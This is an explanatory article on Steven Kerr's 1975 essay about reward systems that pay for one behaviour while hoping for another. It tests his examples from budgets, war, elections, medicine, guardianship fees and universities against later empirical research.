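# Kerr's Folly of Rewarding A While Hoping for B

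## What is the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B?

"The folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B" is a phrase from management research for a mismatch between the behavior an organization rewards (A) and the behavior it wants (B). In a familiar example, a government sets each department's budget for next year by what the department spent this year. A department that saves gets less next year, one that spends everything keeps its budget, and one that overspends may get more. The system rewards spending (A), while the officials who hand out the money hope for thrift (B).

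The phrase is the title of an article that Steven Kerr, an American management scholar then at Ohio State University, published in the *Academy of Management Journal* in 1975. Kerr later became chief learning officer at General Electric and then at Goldman Sachs. The article was published only because the journal's editor broke a tie between two reviewers, but it became one of the best-known papers in its field. In 1995 a sister journal, the *Academy of Management Executive*, republished it as a "classic", with updates by Kerr.

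### A strict definition and looser cases

Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, calls a reward system "fouled up" when the behaviors it rewards "are those which the rewarder is trying to discourage" and "the behavior desired is not being rewarded at all". The 1975 wording was nearly the same. This definition is demanding because it requires both conditions. The budget case meets both, provided that the officials really do want thrift. Kerr allowed, a little dryly, that this "probably is conceivable".

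Many of his other cases do not fit the definition. The 1995 version has a table of six common follies in business, each pairing something managers hope for with something they often reward instead. Three of the pairs fit reasonably well. A company that hopes to shrink does not want its managers to add staff, budget and "Hay points" (scores for the size of a job, which many firms use to set pay), yet it rewards them for doing so. A company that hopes for quality does not want defective goods shipped on schedule, and one that hopes for candor does not want false good news. But a company that hopes for long-term growth and rewards quarterly earnings is not trying to discourage quarterly earnings, because it would like both. Likewise, a company that hopes for teamwork also wants individual effort, and one that hopes its people will set themselves hard targets also wants them to meet their targets.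 In these pairs, A is merely different from B or is part of it.

The other half of the definition, that B earns nothing at all, also doesn't fit some of the cases. Kerr argues that professors neglect teaching because universities reward research, but he mentions that universities do give prizes for teaching. He can fairly complain that these prizes are few and small, but teaching still earns some reward.

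The folly has a strong reading, in which A is what the rewarder wants to stop, and a weak reading, in which A is only something other than B. Most people who use the phrase seem to mean the weak one. *Reward Systems*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the article, sums up Kerr's common pattern as organizations whose rewards do too little to support their goals. That description would cover nearly every organization.

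The two readings need different evidence. If a government wants thrift but pays departments for spending, a critic only has to show that departments respond to the payment, because every response is a loss. If a company wants growth but pays managers for quarterly earnings, a critic has to show both that managers chase those earnings and that they do so at the expense of growth, say by cutting research to raise the quarter's earnings. A defender of the company can accept all of that and still argue that the earnings were worth paying for. The government has no such defense unless it wanted something besides thrift all along.

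### Why people would do A

Kerr's argument rests on the claim that most organisms try to find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, "or at least pretend to do" them, often to the virtual exclusion of unrewarded ones. The strength of this tendency depends on how attractive the rewards are. Kerr thought the claim hardly controversial and named two schools of psychology that would accept it.

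Operant theory, which goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, holds that a person or animal repeats behavior that has brought rewards. Behavior that stops bringing rewards gradually dies out, a process Skinner called extinction. The theory needs no assumptions about what the person believes or intends. Extinction matters most for Kerr's argument because it explains how B could fade even though nobody punishes it.

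Expectancy theory, which the psychologist Victor Vroom set out in 1964, treats people as forecasters. In its simplest form the motivation to do something is a product:

motivation = expectancy × instrumentality × value

Expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is that effort will produce the result. Instrumentality is how likely the result is to bring a given consequence, and value is how much the person wants or dreads that consequence. If a result has several consequences, we multiply instrumentality by value for each one, add the products, and multiply the total by expectancy. In a made-up example, a department head is deciding whether to cut spending. She is 90 percent sure that she can find savings. She sees a 10 percent chance that savings will earn her praise, which she values at 10, and is certain that they will shrink her next budget, which she values at −5. The calculation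 gives 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 − 1 × 5) = −3.6, so she won't make the savings, however sincerely her superiors hope for them.

The theories differ on when the department head learns. On the operant account, she must first experience a budget cut or two, whereas on the expectancy account she need only read the rules or hear about them from a colleague, and even a false rumor would have the same effect. Kerr's phrasing, in which organisms *seek information* about rewards, fits expectancy theory better, but his argument works with either.

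Kerr notes that people may only pretend to do what is rewarded. A rewarder can reward only what it sees, so a convincing imitation of A earns as much as A itself. An organization that rewards A while hoping for B may therefore get neither.

Kerr did not think that formal rewards explain all behavior. He writes that some soldiers will be patriotic without them, and some employees will care about doing the job well. In such cases, he argues, the organization did not cause the good behavior and is "only a fortunate bystander."

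### The terms

The *reward system*, in the broad sense Kerr's cases require, includes every good or bad consequence a person experiences for behaving in a certain way. It covers pay and promotion, as well as the guilt, embarrassment and fear of a lawsuit that Kerr uses to explain why doctors diagnose as they do. With a definition this broad, an observer can find some reward behind almost any behavior after the fact, and the claim that people do what brings rewards risks becoming true by definition. The claim is informative only when someone can identify the reward before checking what people did.

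Kerr borrows a distinction from the sociologist Charles Perrow between two kinds of goal. *Official goals* are deliberately vague, so nobody objects to them, but nobody can act on them either. Kerr's example is that all Americans are entitled to health care. *Operative goals* lose support because they specify where the money will come from and which other aims will have to wait. For example, "prudent use of public funds" is an official goal, while closing two of a department's five regional offices and spending the proceeds on road repair is an operative one. It is easy to hope for B as an official goal without deciding how to fund it or which other aims to postpone.

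Kerr takes the term *personally rational* from the political scientist and economist Herbert Simon. It describes behavior that serves the individual's own goals, regardless of its effect on the organization's. The department head who refuses to economize is being personally rational, not lazy or confused, and a lecture on thrift would not change her incentives.

*Goal displacement* happens when a means to a goal becomes a goal in itself. A department's budget, for example, is meant to pay for a service, but spending it has become the goal if the department's main worry each autumn is how to spend whatever is left.

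Economists describe the same situations in terms of a *principal*, the party that sets the reward, and an *agent*, the party that acts under it. Kerr's article uses neither term. *Monitoring Mechanisms and Budget Variances* (2025), a study of city finances, treats voters as the principal and elected city officials as their agents. It notes that the officials' pay is mostly fixed regardless of performance, so voters have to rely on watching them.

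### How well the budget case stands up

Kerr presents budgets based on last year's spending together with the similar cost-plus contract, under which a buyer repays a contractor's costs and adds a fee for profit. If the fee is 10 percent of costs, a contractor who does a $100 million job for $80 million loses $2 million of profit. The buyer is then rewarding extravagance, which fits Kerr's definition exactly. If the fee is a fixed sum, the contractor earns the same profit either way, so the buyer doesn't reward thrift but doesn't reward waste either. American law has barred federal agencies from using percentage fees since the 1940s, so the federal cost-plus contracts of Kerr's day were a milder case than his proverb for them, "to those who spend shall more be given", suggests.

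For budgets, the size of the reward depends on how closely next year's money follows this year's spending. A formula that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1980, and that *Monitoring Mechanisms and Budget Variances* reproduces, makes this exact. Weitzman wrote it for performance targets. Put in terms of spending, it reads:

next year's budget = *b* × this year's spending + (1 − *b*) × this year's budget + *a*

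The number *b* lies between 0 and 1 and gives the weight of actual spending; *a* is whatever increase or cut the department would get anyway. Suppose *a* is zero and a department with a budget of $10 million spends $9 million. If *b* is 1, which is Kerr's case of a budget that is "a direct function" of spending, next year's budget is $9 million. If *b* is one half, it is $9.5 million. If *b* is 0, the department keeps its $10 million and saving costs it nothing. A department that then lives within its reduced budget never gets the difference back, so when *b* is 1, saving $1 million in one year costs it $1 million in every later year.

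In Weitzman's setting, workers who beat this year's production target face a higher one next year, so they produce less to keep the target low. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The same formula has the opposite effect on a department, which spends more because it wants a large budget.

The closest thing to a direct test is Lee and Plummer's (2007) *Budget Adjustments in Response to Spending Variances*, which followed the budgets of 1,034 Texas school districts from 1995 through 2002. After a district overspent, its next budget tended to rise by more than it fell after a district underspent by the same amount. The pattern was strongest for spending outside the classroom, and it was stronger in districts that faced less competition and less influence from voters. This supports Kerr's proverb for spenders, but savers fare better than he implied, since their budgets are cut by less than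 overspenders' budgets are raised. The study also does not show that anyone overspent in order to get a bigger budget. A district whose heating bills have permanently risen will overspend this year and need a bigger budget next year, even if no one is trying to inflate it.

*Monitoring Mechanisms and Budget Variances* reports a similar asymmetry in the 50 largest American cities. Revenue 1 percent above forecast was associated with a 0.59 percent increase in the next budget, while revenue 1 percent below forecast was associated with a decrease of only 0.21 percent. This result supports the ratchet more than it supports Kerr, because a city that collects more tax than it expected has not been rewarded for spending.

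Federal procurement provides evidence of how people behave under such rules. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on procurement in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week during the rest of the year. The information technology projects they bought at year's end also received substantially lower quality ratings. These findings are hard to reconcile with a hope for prudence. However, the rule here is slightly different because agencies lose any money they haven't spent by the end of the year. That could cause the rush even if unspent money had no effect on the next year's budget.

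Many people in the American government believe that an agency that saves $10 million will lose the full $10 million from its next budget, or in Weitzman's terms, that *b* is 1. The Texas figures suggest that, at least in school districts, the penalty for saving is smaller than the reward for overspending. If expectancy theory is right, though, this belief drives the spending, and officials who never save will never find out that it is too pessimistic.

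### Earlier work on the same problem

Researchers had been describing such problems for decades before Kerr. Rothstein (2008), in *Holding Accountability to Account*, traces the warnings to a 1938 book by Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon on measuring city services. Ridley and Simon concluded that numerical measures were mostly unsuitable, because a public service has several purposes and somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

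The sociologist Robert Merton wrote the classic description of goal displacement in a 1940 essay. Large organizations train officials to follow rules, and over time, in a phrase Rothstein quotes from Merton's later book, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". Merton's officials have transferred their loyalty from the organization's aims to the details of its procedures, and are not acting for a bonus. Kerr's version doesn't require this change, because people can keep their own goals throughout and do whatever is rewarded.

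Another sociologist, Blau (1963), closely studied two government agencies in *The dynamics of bureaucracy*, first published in 1955. V. F. Ridgway drew on that work in a 1956 article on the harmful effects of performance measures, which the accounting professor James R. Martin has summarized. At a public employment office, supervisors judged interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so the interviewers rushed, and few applicants found jobs. Investigators at a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, and toward the end of the month they picked quick, easy cases while more urgent ones waited. These are follies on the weak reading, because the employment office did want interviews, as a step toward placing people.

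Ridgway also doubted that measuring more things would solve the problem. With several measures, people have to guess how to trade one off against another. A composite score fixes the weights, but one that the Air Force used brought tension, lower morale and antagonism between crews. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, a web page on Ridgway's article, later writers have most often quoted his point that people treat even a measure meant only for information as a definition of what matters in the job. If that is right, a manager can cause the folly without tying any reward to the measure.

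Kerr's article came out in the same year as the paper in which the economist Charles Goodhart made a similar remark about monetary statistics. Kerr widened Ridgway's subject from measures to rewards of any kind, including many that involve no number, and he blamed whoever set the reward. He did not claim to have discovered the principle. In 1995 he recalled the readers who had enjoyed the article and wondered "whether there was much in it that they didn't know". He pointed out that parents already tell the daughter who is about to cut her birthday cake that her brother will choose the first piece.

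## Do Kerr's cases from war, politics, medicine and universities hold up?

Every case of the folly rests on two claims: that someone rewards A while hoping for B, and that people do A because it is rewarded. In his cases from public life, Kerr argued at length for the first claim and mostly assumed the second. Later researchers have tested several of the cases, usually without Kerr in mind.

### War

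In Kerr's war case, the army wants soldiers to obey dangerous orders (B) rather than avoid them (A), and the reward it controls is the trip home. American soldiers in the Second World War went home when their side had won, so Kerr reasons that a rational soldier, patriotic or not, "probably found it expedient to obey." Soldiers in Vietnam went home at the end of a tour, usually twelve months for the army, however the war was going. Kerr adds that a mutineer in Vietnam was far more likely to get a rest than a punishment, though he gives no figures. If he is right, disobeying was rational for the individual soldier.

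Kerr overlooks what economists call the free-rider problem in his reasoning about the Second World War. One rifleman among millions could not noticeably shorten the war. If he hung back while the others fought, he would go home on the same day as they did, with a better chance of surviving until then. In the terms of expectancy theory, the instrumentality of his obedience was close to zero in both Vietnam and the Second World War, while the danger was real. Punishment probably explains some of the obedience that Kerr attributes to the wish to go home. American military courts convicted about 21,000 men of desertion during the Second World War, although the army executed only one of them, Eddie Slovik.

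Many soldiers did connect fighting with going home, much as Kerr supposed, even if one man's fighting made no difference to when he got there. *The American Soldier* (1949), by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues, used wartime surveys in which infantrymen said what had kept them going in combat. The most common answer, from 39 percent of enlisted men, was wanting to get the job over with. Loyalty to the group came next, at 14 percent.

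Kerr also leaves out the Americans who had fixed tours in that war. Heavy bomber crews of the Eighth Air Force, based in England, went home after 25 missions, which commanders later raised to 30 and then 35. These men could finish whether or not Germany was losing, and they kept flying through 1943, when most crews could not expect to survive the full tour. But a mission counted only if the crew flew it, while a year in Vietnam counted whether a soldier looked for the enemy or avoided him. If the Vietnam tour rewarded avoidance, it did so because it was measured in time, and a fixed tour can be measured in missions instead.

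Rewarding crews by the mission also had a weakness. British night bomber crews, who flew a first tour of 30 operations, tended to release their bombs slightly early, so the bombing crept back from the target along the line of approach. Bomber Command used cameras to check where each crew had been when it bombed. The early releases look like the pretending Kerr mentions at the start of his article, although frightened men flying through anti-aircraft fire might have released early under any reward system.

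Most infantrymen had no fixed tour, and some army psychiatrists thought this was ruining them. John Appel and Gilbert Beebe (1946), writing in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, concluded that practically every man in a rifle battalion who escaped other injury would eventually break down. An infantryman's realistic ways out were death, capture, a wound or collapse, and many men regarded a wound as a blessing. The arrangement Kerr presents as sound therefore rewarded getting hurt. Appel and Beebe recommended a limit on combat duty, which is closer to the arrangement he criticizes.

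Not every soldier went home after victory either. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, a soldier needed 85 points for discharge. He earned one for each month of service, another for each month overseas, five for each campaign or decoration, and twelve for each of up to three children. Men with low scores could expect to go to the Pacific. The scheme rewarded past service and danger, but it took effect only after the fighting in Europe was over, so it does little to explain why soldiers had obeyed there.

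There is evidence that soldiers in Vietnam behaved differently as their year ran out. The sociologist Charles Moskos, who spent time with combat units there in 1965 and 1967, described men who were most effective in the middle of the tour and grew reluctant to take risks toward the end. Thomas Thayer, who had analyzed the war for the Pentagon, reported in *War Without Fronts* (1985) that roughly twice as many soldiers died in the first half of their tours as in the second. Kerr's argument predicts this difference, but we would also see it if soldiers simply got better at staying alive or moved to safer jobs after six months, and the totals cannot separate these explanations.

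Kerr's most dramatic evidence is "fragging", the killing of officers by their own men, often with a fragmentation grenade. In *Fragging*, the fullest study of the subject, George Lepre (2011) counted nearly 900 known or suspected attacks with explosives between 1969 and 1972, with 99 deaths. Two facts count against the one-year tour as the cause. First, the tour was in force from the start of the large American deployment in 1965, but fragging became common only toward the end of the decade, as the United States began to withdraw, so the tour alone cannot explain the increase. Second, many of the attacks took place in rear areas, where officers were not ordering men into combat. The psychiatrist Thomas Bond (1976) studied 28 men imprisoned for such attacks and found that most had served in support units and had been drunk or drugged at the time.

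The tour of duty may have given soldiers less to lose by refusing orders once they stopped believing in the war. But Kerr presents it as the reason the army was obedient in 1944 and mutinous in 1970, and the two armies differed in many other ways.

### Politics

In politics, voters set the reward. They supposedly want candidates to state operative goals and their costs (B), but they withhold votes from candidates who do and support those who stick to official goals (A). Staying vague is therefore rational for a candidate who needs a majority.

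Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, tested part of this. In survey experiments, they varied whether a hypothetical candidate took a precise or vague position and asked people how they would vote. On average, vagueness did not put voters off and may have attracted them. Vagueness helped most when the candidates had party labels. Voters assumed that a vague candidate from their own party agreed with them, but did not assume the worst about one from the other party. Zeynep Somer-Topcu (2015) found something similar in real European elections, where parties that appealed to a broad range of positions tended to gain votes.

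These results support Kerr's account of what voters reward, but give less support to his account of what they want. If people happily read their own views into a vague promise, they may not have been hoping for a precise one, in which case this is not an example of rewarding A while hoping for B.

They also concern vagueness about positions, while Kerr's complaint is about costs. The evidence on costs conflicts. Evelyne Hübscher, Thomas Sattler and Markus Wagner (2021), in *Voter Responses to Fiscal Austerity*, ran survey experiments in five European countries and found that a government's chances of re-election fell sharply if it proposed austerity. Spending cuts hurt it more than tax increases. Earlier, Alberto Alesina, Dorian Carloni and Giampaolo Lecce had studied elections in 19 rich countries from 1975 to 2008 and found no sign that governments which cut deficits quickly were more likely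 to lose office. But governments choose when to cut, and one that expects to be voted out for cutting may not try. That would make austerity look less politically damaging in election results than in the experiments.

Even the two experiments above don't show how much voters punish candor itself. A candidate who says "I will raise your taxes" both reveals a cost and proposes one, and voters may object only to the tax. Walter Mondale told the Democratic convention in 1984 that he would raise taxes and that his opponent, Ronald Reagan, would too but wouldn't admit it. Mondale then lost 49 states. His defeat is the standard anecdote for the view that candor loses elections, but Reagan was a popular president in a growing economy and would very likely have won anyway. A proper test, unlike either experiment, would present two candidates with the same plan and the same costs, have only one of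 them spell out the costs, and tell voters that the other's plan has costs as well.

### Medicine: what the X-ray figures can prove

Doctors can call a well person sick, which Kerr labels a type 1 error, or call a sick person well, a type 2 error. Society hopes for accurate diagnoses (B) but, according to Kerr, rewards false alarms (A). He argues that doctors who miss an illness face guilt, embarrassment and malpractice suits, while those who call a well person sick gain fees and steady customers who "will not embarrass the doctor by dying abruptly." Doctors therefore act in their own interest when they prefer false alarms.

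The 1975 article backed this up with a study of 14,867 chest films that doctors had read for signs of tuberculosis. The readings produced 1,216 false positives and 24 false negatives, a ratio of about 50 to 1. These figures come from the radiologist L. H. Garland's *Studies on the accuracy of diagnostic procedures* (1959), which the 1995 version cites without repeating the numbers.

The ratio compares counts from groups of very different sizes, so it doesn't show which mistake the readers were more prone to make. Almost everyone in a mass screening is healthy, so there are many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a case. A fair comparison would use the share of the sick whom the readers missed and the share of the healthy whom they flagged, and both depend on how many people were sick. If 100 were sick, to take a number for illustration, the readers missed 24 percent of the sick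 and wrongly flagged 1,216 of the 14,767 healthy people, or about 8 percent. Their error rate would then be about three times as high for sick people as for healthy ones.

| People who really had the disease | Share of the sick missed | Share of the healthy flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 8.2% |
| 288 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 8.8% |

The two rates are equal if about 288 people, or 2 percent of those screened, were sick. If fewer were sick, the readers were worse at catching disease than at clearing the healthy. If more were sick, they leaned toward diagnosing illness, as Kerr says. The 50 to 1 ratio is the same in every row, so it can't show which way they leaned.

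Garland's other findings count against Kerr. *Radiologic errors past present and future* (Berlin, 2014) reports that experienced radiologists missed 30 percent of the films that showed disease and wrongly saw disease in only 2 percent of those that did not. They also disagreed with their own earlier readings 20 percent of the time. The 2 percent is well below the 8 percent in Kerr's figures, so the two sets probably come from different readings. Still, if the readers in Kerr's example had also missed 30 percent, their 24 misses would imply only 80 sick people, close to the illustrative 100. Garland's contemporaries seem to have found the misses more troubling than the false alarms.

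Even if the readers did lean toward false alarms, they might have done so for the patients' sake rather than their own. If missing a case does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, a reader who cares only about patients should flag anyone whose chance of disease is above 1 in 21. False alarms also did fairly little harm, since a suspicious reading in the mass screening of the period was not a diagnosis. It led to further examination, and a full-size film often cleared the person straight away.

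This problem persists with tuberculosis. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Tuberculosis misdiagnoses are common and can be deadly* describes a recent estimate of more than two million false positive diagnoses and one million false negatives. False positives again outnumber false negatives, which supports Kerr, but the error rates again do not support him. The researchers assumed that 25 percent of the people doctors evaluated had the disease, or one sick person for every three healthy ones, so a sick person was about one and a half times as likely as a healthy one to be misdiagnosed.

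Menzies, one of the researchers, attributes the errors to poor tests and to clinicians having to make their best guess from symptoms. The researchers don't blame lawsuits or fees. Michigan Public (2026) reports that well over a third of diagnoses in low- and middle-income countries are made without a positive test result. It also quotes Lucica Ditiu, head of the Stop TB Partnership, who fears that publicity about misdiagnosis could make clinicians reluctant to diagnose the disease at all. If so, penalizing false diagnoses would lead clinicians to miss more real cases.

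### Medicine: lawsuits

Better evidence for Kerr's claim comes from research on "defensive medicine", meaning care that doctors provide because they fear a lawsuit. Similar patients who differ only in whether they can sue are hard to find, but the American military has some. Active-duty personnel cannot sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base, but retirees and the dependents of active-duty personnel can. Anyone in the military health system can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital.

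The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used these rules to study the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains the method. The economists first compared active-duty patients treated on base, who could not sue, with those treated off base, who could. Military and civilian hospitals differ in other ways, so they measured the same gap among dependents and retirees, who could sue in both places, and used it to remove the effect of the hospital. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which pushed active-duty patients into civilian hospitals and so gave them the right to sue.

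Under both approaches, patients who could not sue received about 5 percent less inpatient care. The difference was larger for diagnostic testing, at 22 percent. In the published version, *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) call this "suggestive evidence" and report no measurable harm to patients from the reduction in care. If the extra care prompted by the threat of lawsuits does patients no good, the law rewards something that nobody wants, which is close to what Kerr had in mind.

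Five percent of hospital spending is a lot of money, but 95 percent of the care remains when the threat of a suit disappears. The study does not measure guilt or embarrassment, which a military doctor can feel as much as a civilian one. It also provides little evidence about fees, because military doctors are more likely to be on salary and active-duty patients are healthier than most. Finally, it measures tests and treatment, while Kerr's claim was about *diagnoses*. A doctor can order an unnecessary scan and then correctly tell the patient that nothing is wrong.

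Mammography is closer to diagnosis, because a radiologist who recalls a healthy woman for more tests has raised a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice fears may initiate more false-positive mammograms in North America*, a news article on a 2003 study led by the physician Joann Elmore, reports that screening programs in North America produced a higher percentage of false positives than similar programs elsewhere. The researchers named fear of litigation as a possible cause. But countries also differ in how they train radiologists and how often they screen, among other things, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of lawsuits.

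In a later study, *Does Litigation Influence Medical Practice?*, Elmore, Taplin and colleagues (2005) asked radiologists about their malpractice worries and then looked at how often the same radiologists recalled patients. According to *Concerns about medical malpractice suits may lead to more diagnostic mammograms*, a summary of the study, 76 percent of the 124 who responded were concerned about malpractice suits, about half had faced a claim, and 58.5 percent said their concern had moderately or greatly increased the number of biopsies they recommended. But radiologists who were more worried, or who had already faced a claim, did not recall more women or raise more false alarms than the others.

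Perhaps radiologists overstate how much the law affects them, as people may when they dislike the law. Or perhaps nearly all of them are worried enough to recall more women than they otherwise would, in which case comparing the very worried with the fairly worried would show little. Kerr's example would hold up under the second explanation, but testing it would require a group of radiologists with nothing to fear from the law, and the study had none.

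Surveys of doctors elsewhere have the same weakness. *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan* reports that 84.4 percent of 211 physicians practiced defensive medicine, but their average intensity score was only 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers surveyed physicians they could easily reach. About 61 percent rated their own understanding of the country's malpractice law as poor, so many of these doctors were not responding to a detailed knowledge of the penalties.

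*Why clinicians overtest*, a review of 65 articles, found that 34 named fear of litigation as a cause of unnecessary tests and diagnoses, while several studies considered it a minor factor. One study in the review bears directly on Kerr's claim. It found that pathologists who worried about lawsuits tended to need less evidence before calling a tumor malignant or indeterminate. In another, often cited in writing on defensive medicine, 97 percent of the American emergency physicians surveyed said they ordered scans they thought unnecessary, out of fear of being sued and of missing an unlikely diagnosis. That answer combines two motives, and the fear of missing a diagnosis might reflect conscientiousness.

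The measured effects of lawsuits on medical practice can be modest, as studies of cesarean births show. *Behavioural factors associated with fear of litigation*, a 2023 review, cites one American study in which a sizable rise in lawsuits (one standard deviation) went with an increase of about 7 percent in the risk of a cesarean. In another study, 17.2 percent of clinicians who had been sued recommended the operation, compared with 11.3 percent of those who had not. A third found only a modest effect on obstetricians who had been sued and on their colleagues.

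Kerr was right that the threat of a lawsuit changes what some doctors do, but the idea that it dominates their judgment has little support. If lawsuits drove a large share of medical care, laws that limit them should save a lot of money. *Defensive healthcare practice*, a 2024 review, describes an earlier survey of research on such laws, in which about half of the studies found lower spending and half found no significant effect.

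### Medicine: fees

Kerr's other charge was that false alarms bring in money, since a doctor who is paid for each service earns more from a patient who needs more services. The evidence for this charge is more consistent. In 1997 Medicare, the American insurance program for older people, redrew the areas it used for setting doctors' fees. Fees rose in some places and fell in others for reasons unrelated to local patients. Jeffrey Clemens and Joshua Gottlieb (2014) found that a 2 percent increase in fees led to about a 3 percent increase in care. Elective procedures such as cataract surgery responded most strongly, as one would expect if fees affect decisions most where doctors have discretion.

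In an earlier experiment, Gerald Hickson and colleagues (1987) randomly assigned pediatric residents at a clinic to receive either a fee per visit or a flat salary. The residents who earned fees scheduled more visits, largely for children who were well. This fits Kerr's claim that doctors are rewarded for a steady stream of healthy customers. But children in the fee group also made fewer trips to the emergency room, so some of the additional visits may have been useful. This suggests that rewarding A can also produce a little B.

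The most direct test of paying for diagnoses comes from Medicare, which pays private insurers more for members whose recorded diagnoses make them look sicker. In ordinary Medicare, most payments don't depend on diagnoses this way. Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that the same person would look 6 to 16 percent sicker on paper in a private plan than in ordinary Medicare. Some of the added diagnoses are surely correct, because doctors in ordinary Medicare have little reason to write everything down. But the reward clearly produces more recorded diagnoses even when patients are no sicker.

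### The Broward County fees

In 1995 Kerr added a case from Broward County, Florida, where three court-appointed experts examined any elderly or disabled person whose competence was in question. A psychiatrist received $325 for finding the person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. The court-appointed lawyer representing that person earned $325 for losing and $175 for winning. Of the 598 proceedings completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity, which Kerr implies is unsurprising.

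These fees are hard to defend as an incentive. The court hopes for an honest examination (B) but pays 2.6 times as much for a finding of incapacity (A) as for the alternative, so leaning toward incapacity is financially rational for the examiner. If the fees were as Kerr describes them, the first claim in his case is true.

The second claim rests on the 570 findings. A rate of 95 percent sounds suspicious, but Kerr doesn't compare it with the rate in courts that paid the same fee for either answer. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Analysis Yields Portrait of Elderly Wards* offers a rough comparison. It reports on an Associated Press study of more than 2,200 guardianship cases across the country, dating back to 1980, in which judges approved 97 percent of the petitions. Studies of individual courts have also found that judges approve nearly every petition that reaches them. By that standard,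 Broward was slightly less likely than average to take away a person's rights.

The comparison is imperfect, because the national cases are older and some of the other courts may have had bad incentives of their own, but it still makes the high rate unsurprising. Families and hospitals usually bring a petition only when something is badly wrong, and doubtful cases tend to drop out before a hearing. From a baseline of 97 percent, outcome-based fees could hardly have raised the rate. They could still have caused wrongful findings in particular cases without noticeably changing the overall rate.

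Broward's courts had been quick to find people incompetent for years before 1993. In 1987, reporters for the Associated Press' *Guardianship* (1987) watched a hearing in Fort Lauderdale, the county seat. Court-appointed lawyers there received $125 for a brief interview. Dennis Koson, a psychiatrist who had studied 200 of the county's cases, found that these lawyers told judges 90 percent of the time that no hearing was necessary. In 44 percent of cases, the person's own lawyer also sat on the committee that judged competence. One lawyer told the reporters that five to ten minutes of conversation was enough to decide. A state appeals court ended the waived hearings that summer. Lawyers paid $125 for ten minutes' work have a reason to be quick whatever they conclude, so haste and weak representation could explain some wrongful findings even without a bonus for finding people incompetent.

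Hospitals also had money at stake. The Miami Herald's *Guardians often profit at expense of the ill*, from November 1994, examined every guardianship case filed in Broward in the first two months of 1993. More than 40 percent of the people in incapacity proceedings were in a hospital when the process began. Once insurers stopped paying, hospitals wanted to discharge confused patients quickly, and several in the area paid guardians or lawyers at least $1,200 to start proceedings. Nearly 20 percent of the hospital patients died before their hearings.

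These facts suggest that many of the people in Kerr's 598 proceedings were gravely ill, which makes a high rate of incapacity less suspicious. They also show how people who were only temporarily confused could end up in court. In one 1992 case, a judge revoked the guardianship of a retired state worker a month after he left the hospital and found him "not incapacitated in any respect"; friends blamed a bad reaction to medication. If there was a folly in Broward, the hospitals' payments may have mattered more than the examiners', because they determined who came before the examiners.

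Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of incapacity, according to a 1999 text of the statute from the Florida Senate. That standard is well above a balance of probabilities. Until 1996 the county paid the examiners. An amendment that year ended the county's responsibility except where the person was poor, and left unclear who should pay when the court found a person competent. In *Ehrlich v. Karen Severson, M.D.* (2008), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal considered the case of a woman who had defeated an incapacity petition and was then ordered to pay the committee that had examined her. The court agreed that examiners' pay should not depend on the outcome, but held that the law did not require her to pay. It could not say who should, and asked the legislature to decide. Until that was settled, an examiner who found a person competent risked receiving nothing, which was worse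 than the $125 fee Kerr had criticized.

### Universities: research and teaching

Society hopes that professors will teach well (B), but universities reward them mainly for research and publications (A). Kerr explains that it is rational for a professor to put research first, because universities rarely punish poor teaching and publications impress other universities, while a reputation for teaching is hard to document and doesn't carry over to a new employer.

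*Beyond the Rhetoric* (2005), by the higher education scholar James Fairweather, supports the first claim. It used large national surveys of American faculty from the 1990s and found that professors who spent more of their time teaching tended to earn less, while those who published more tended to earn more. The pattern extended beyond research universities, so even colleges that exist mainly to teach seem to have paid a premium for research. The surveys measured how much time people spent teaching, not how well they taught, so we don't know whether a brilliant teacher could make up the difference. They also don't show why the premium exists. A college may have to match offers from other universities whether or not it shares their priorities.

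It is harder to show that professors respond to such rewards, but a change at one business school provides some evidence. In the early 1990s, the University of Rochester's business school began to give teaching more weight in its rewards, partly in response to magazine rankings. James Brickley and Jerold Zimmerman (2001), two of its professors, found that teaching ratings jumped almost at once and that research output later fell. This fits the economists' model of divided effort, in which a stronger reward for one task draws effort away from another. The study covers a single school and has no control group, and student ratings can rise for reasons other than better teaching. Even so, the speed of the change suggests that the professors could have earned higher ratings earlier but had not thought it worth the effort.

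Kerr dismisses the idea that "good research and good teaching go together" as a cliché. The evidence mostly supports him, though it does not show that research and teaching conflict either. John Hattie and Herbert Marsh (1996) combined 58 studies and found an average correlation of 0.06 between the two, which is practically zero. If research badly damaged teaching, we would expect a clearly negative correlation. But some professors may have the energy to do both well, and their success could hide the trade-off each of them faces.

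A study at Northwestern University measured learning more directly. David Figlio, Morton Schapiro and Kevin Soter (2015) followed more than 15,000 first-year students and recorded whether they took another course in a subject after the introductory one, and what grade they got in it. Students were more likely to take another course, and got better grades in it, when their first teacher was not on the tenure track. This is consistent with Kerr, because teachers off the tenure track keep their jobs largely by teaching, whereas professors on it have to publish. But the result could also arise because Northwestern hires different kinds of people for the two jobs.

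### Universities: grades and knowledge

Universities hope that students will learn (B), while graduate schools, employers and parents reward grades (A). Kerr calls this goal displacement and concludes that files of old exams, bought term papers and plagiarism "should come as no surprise".

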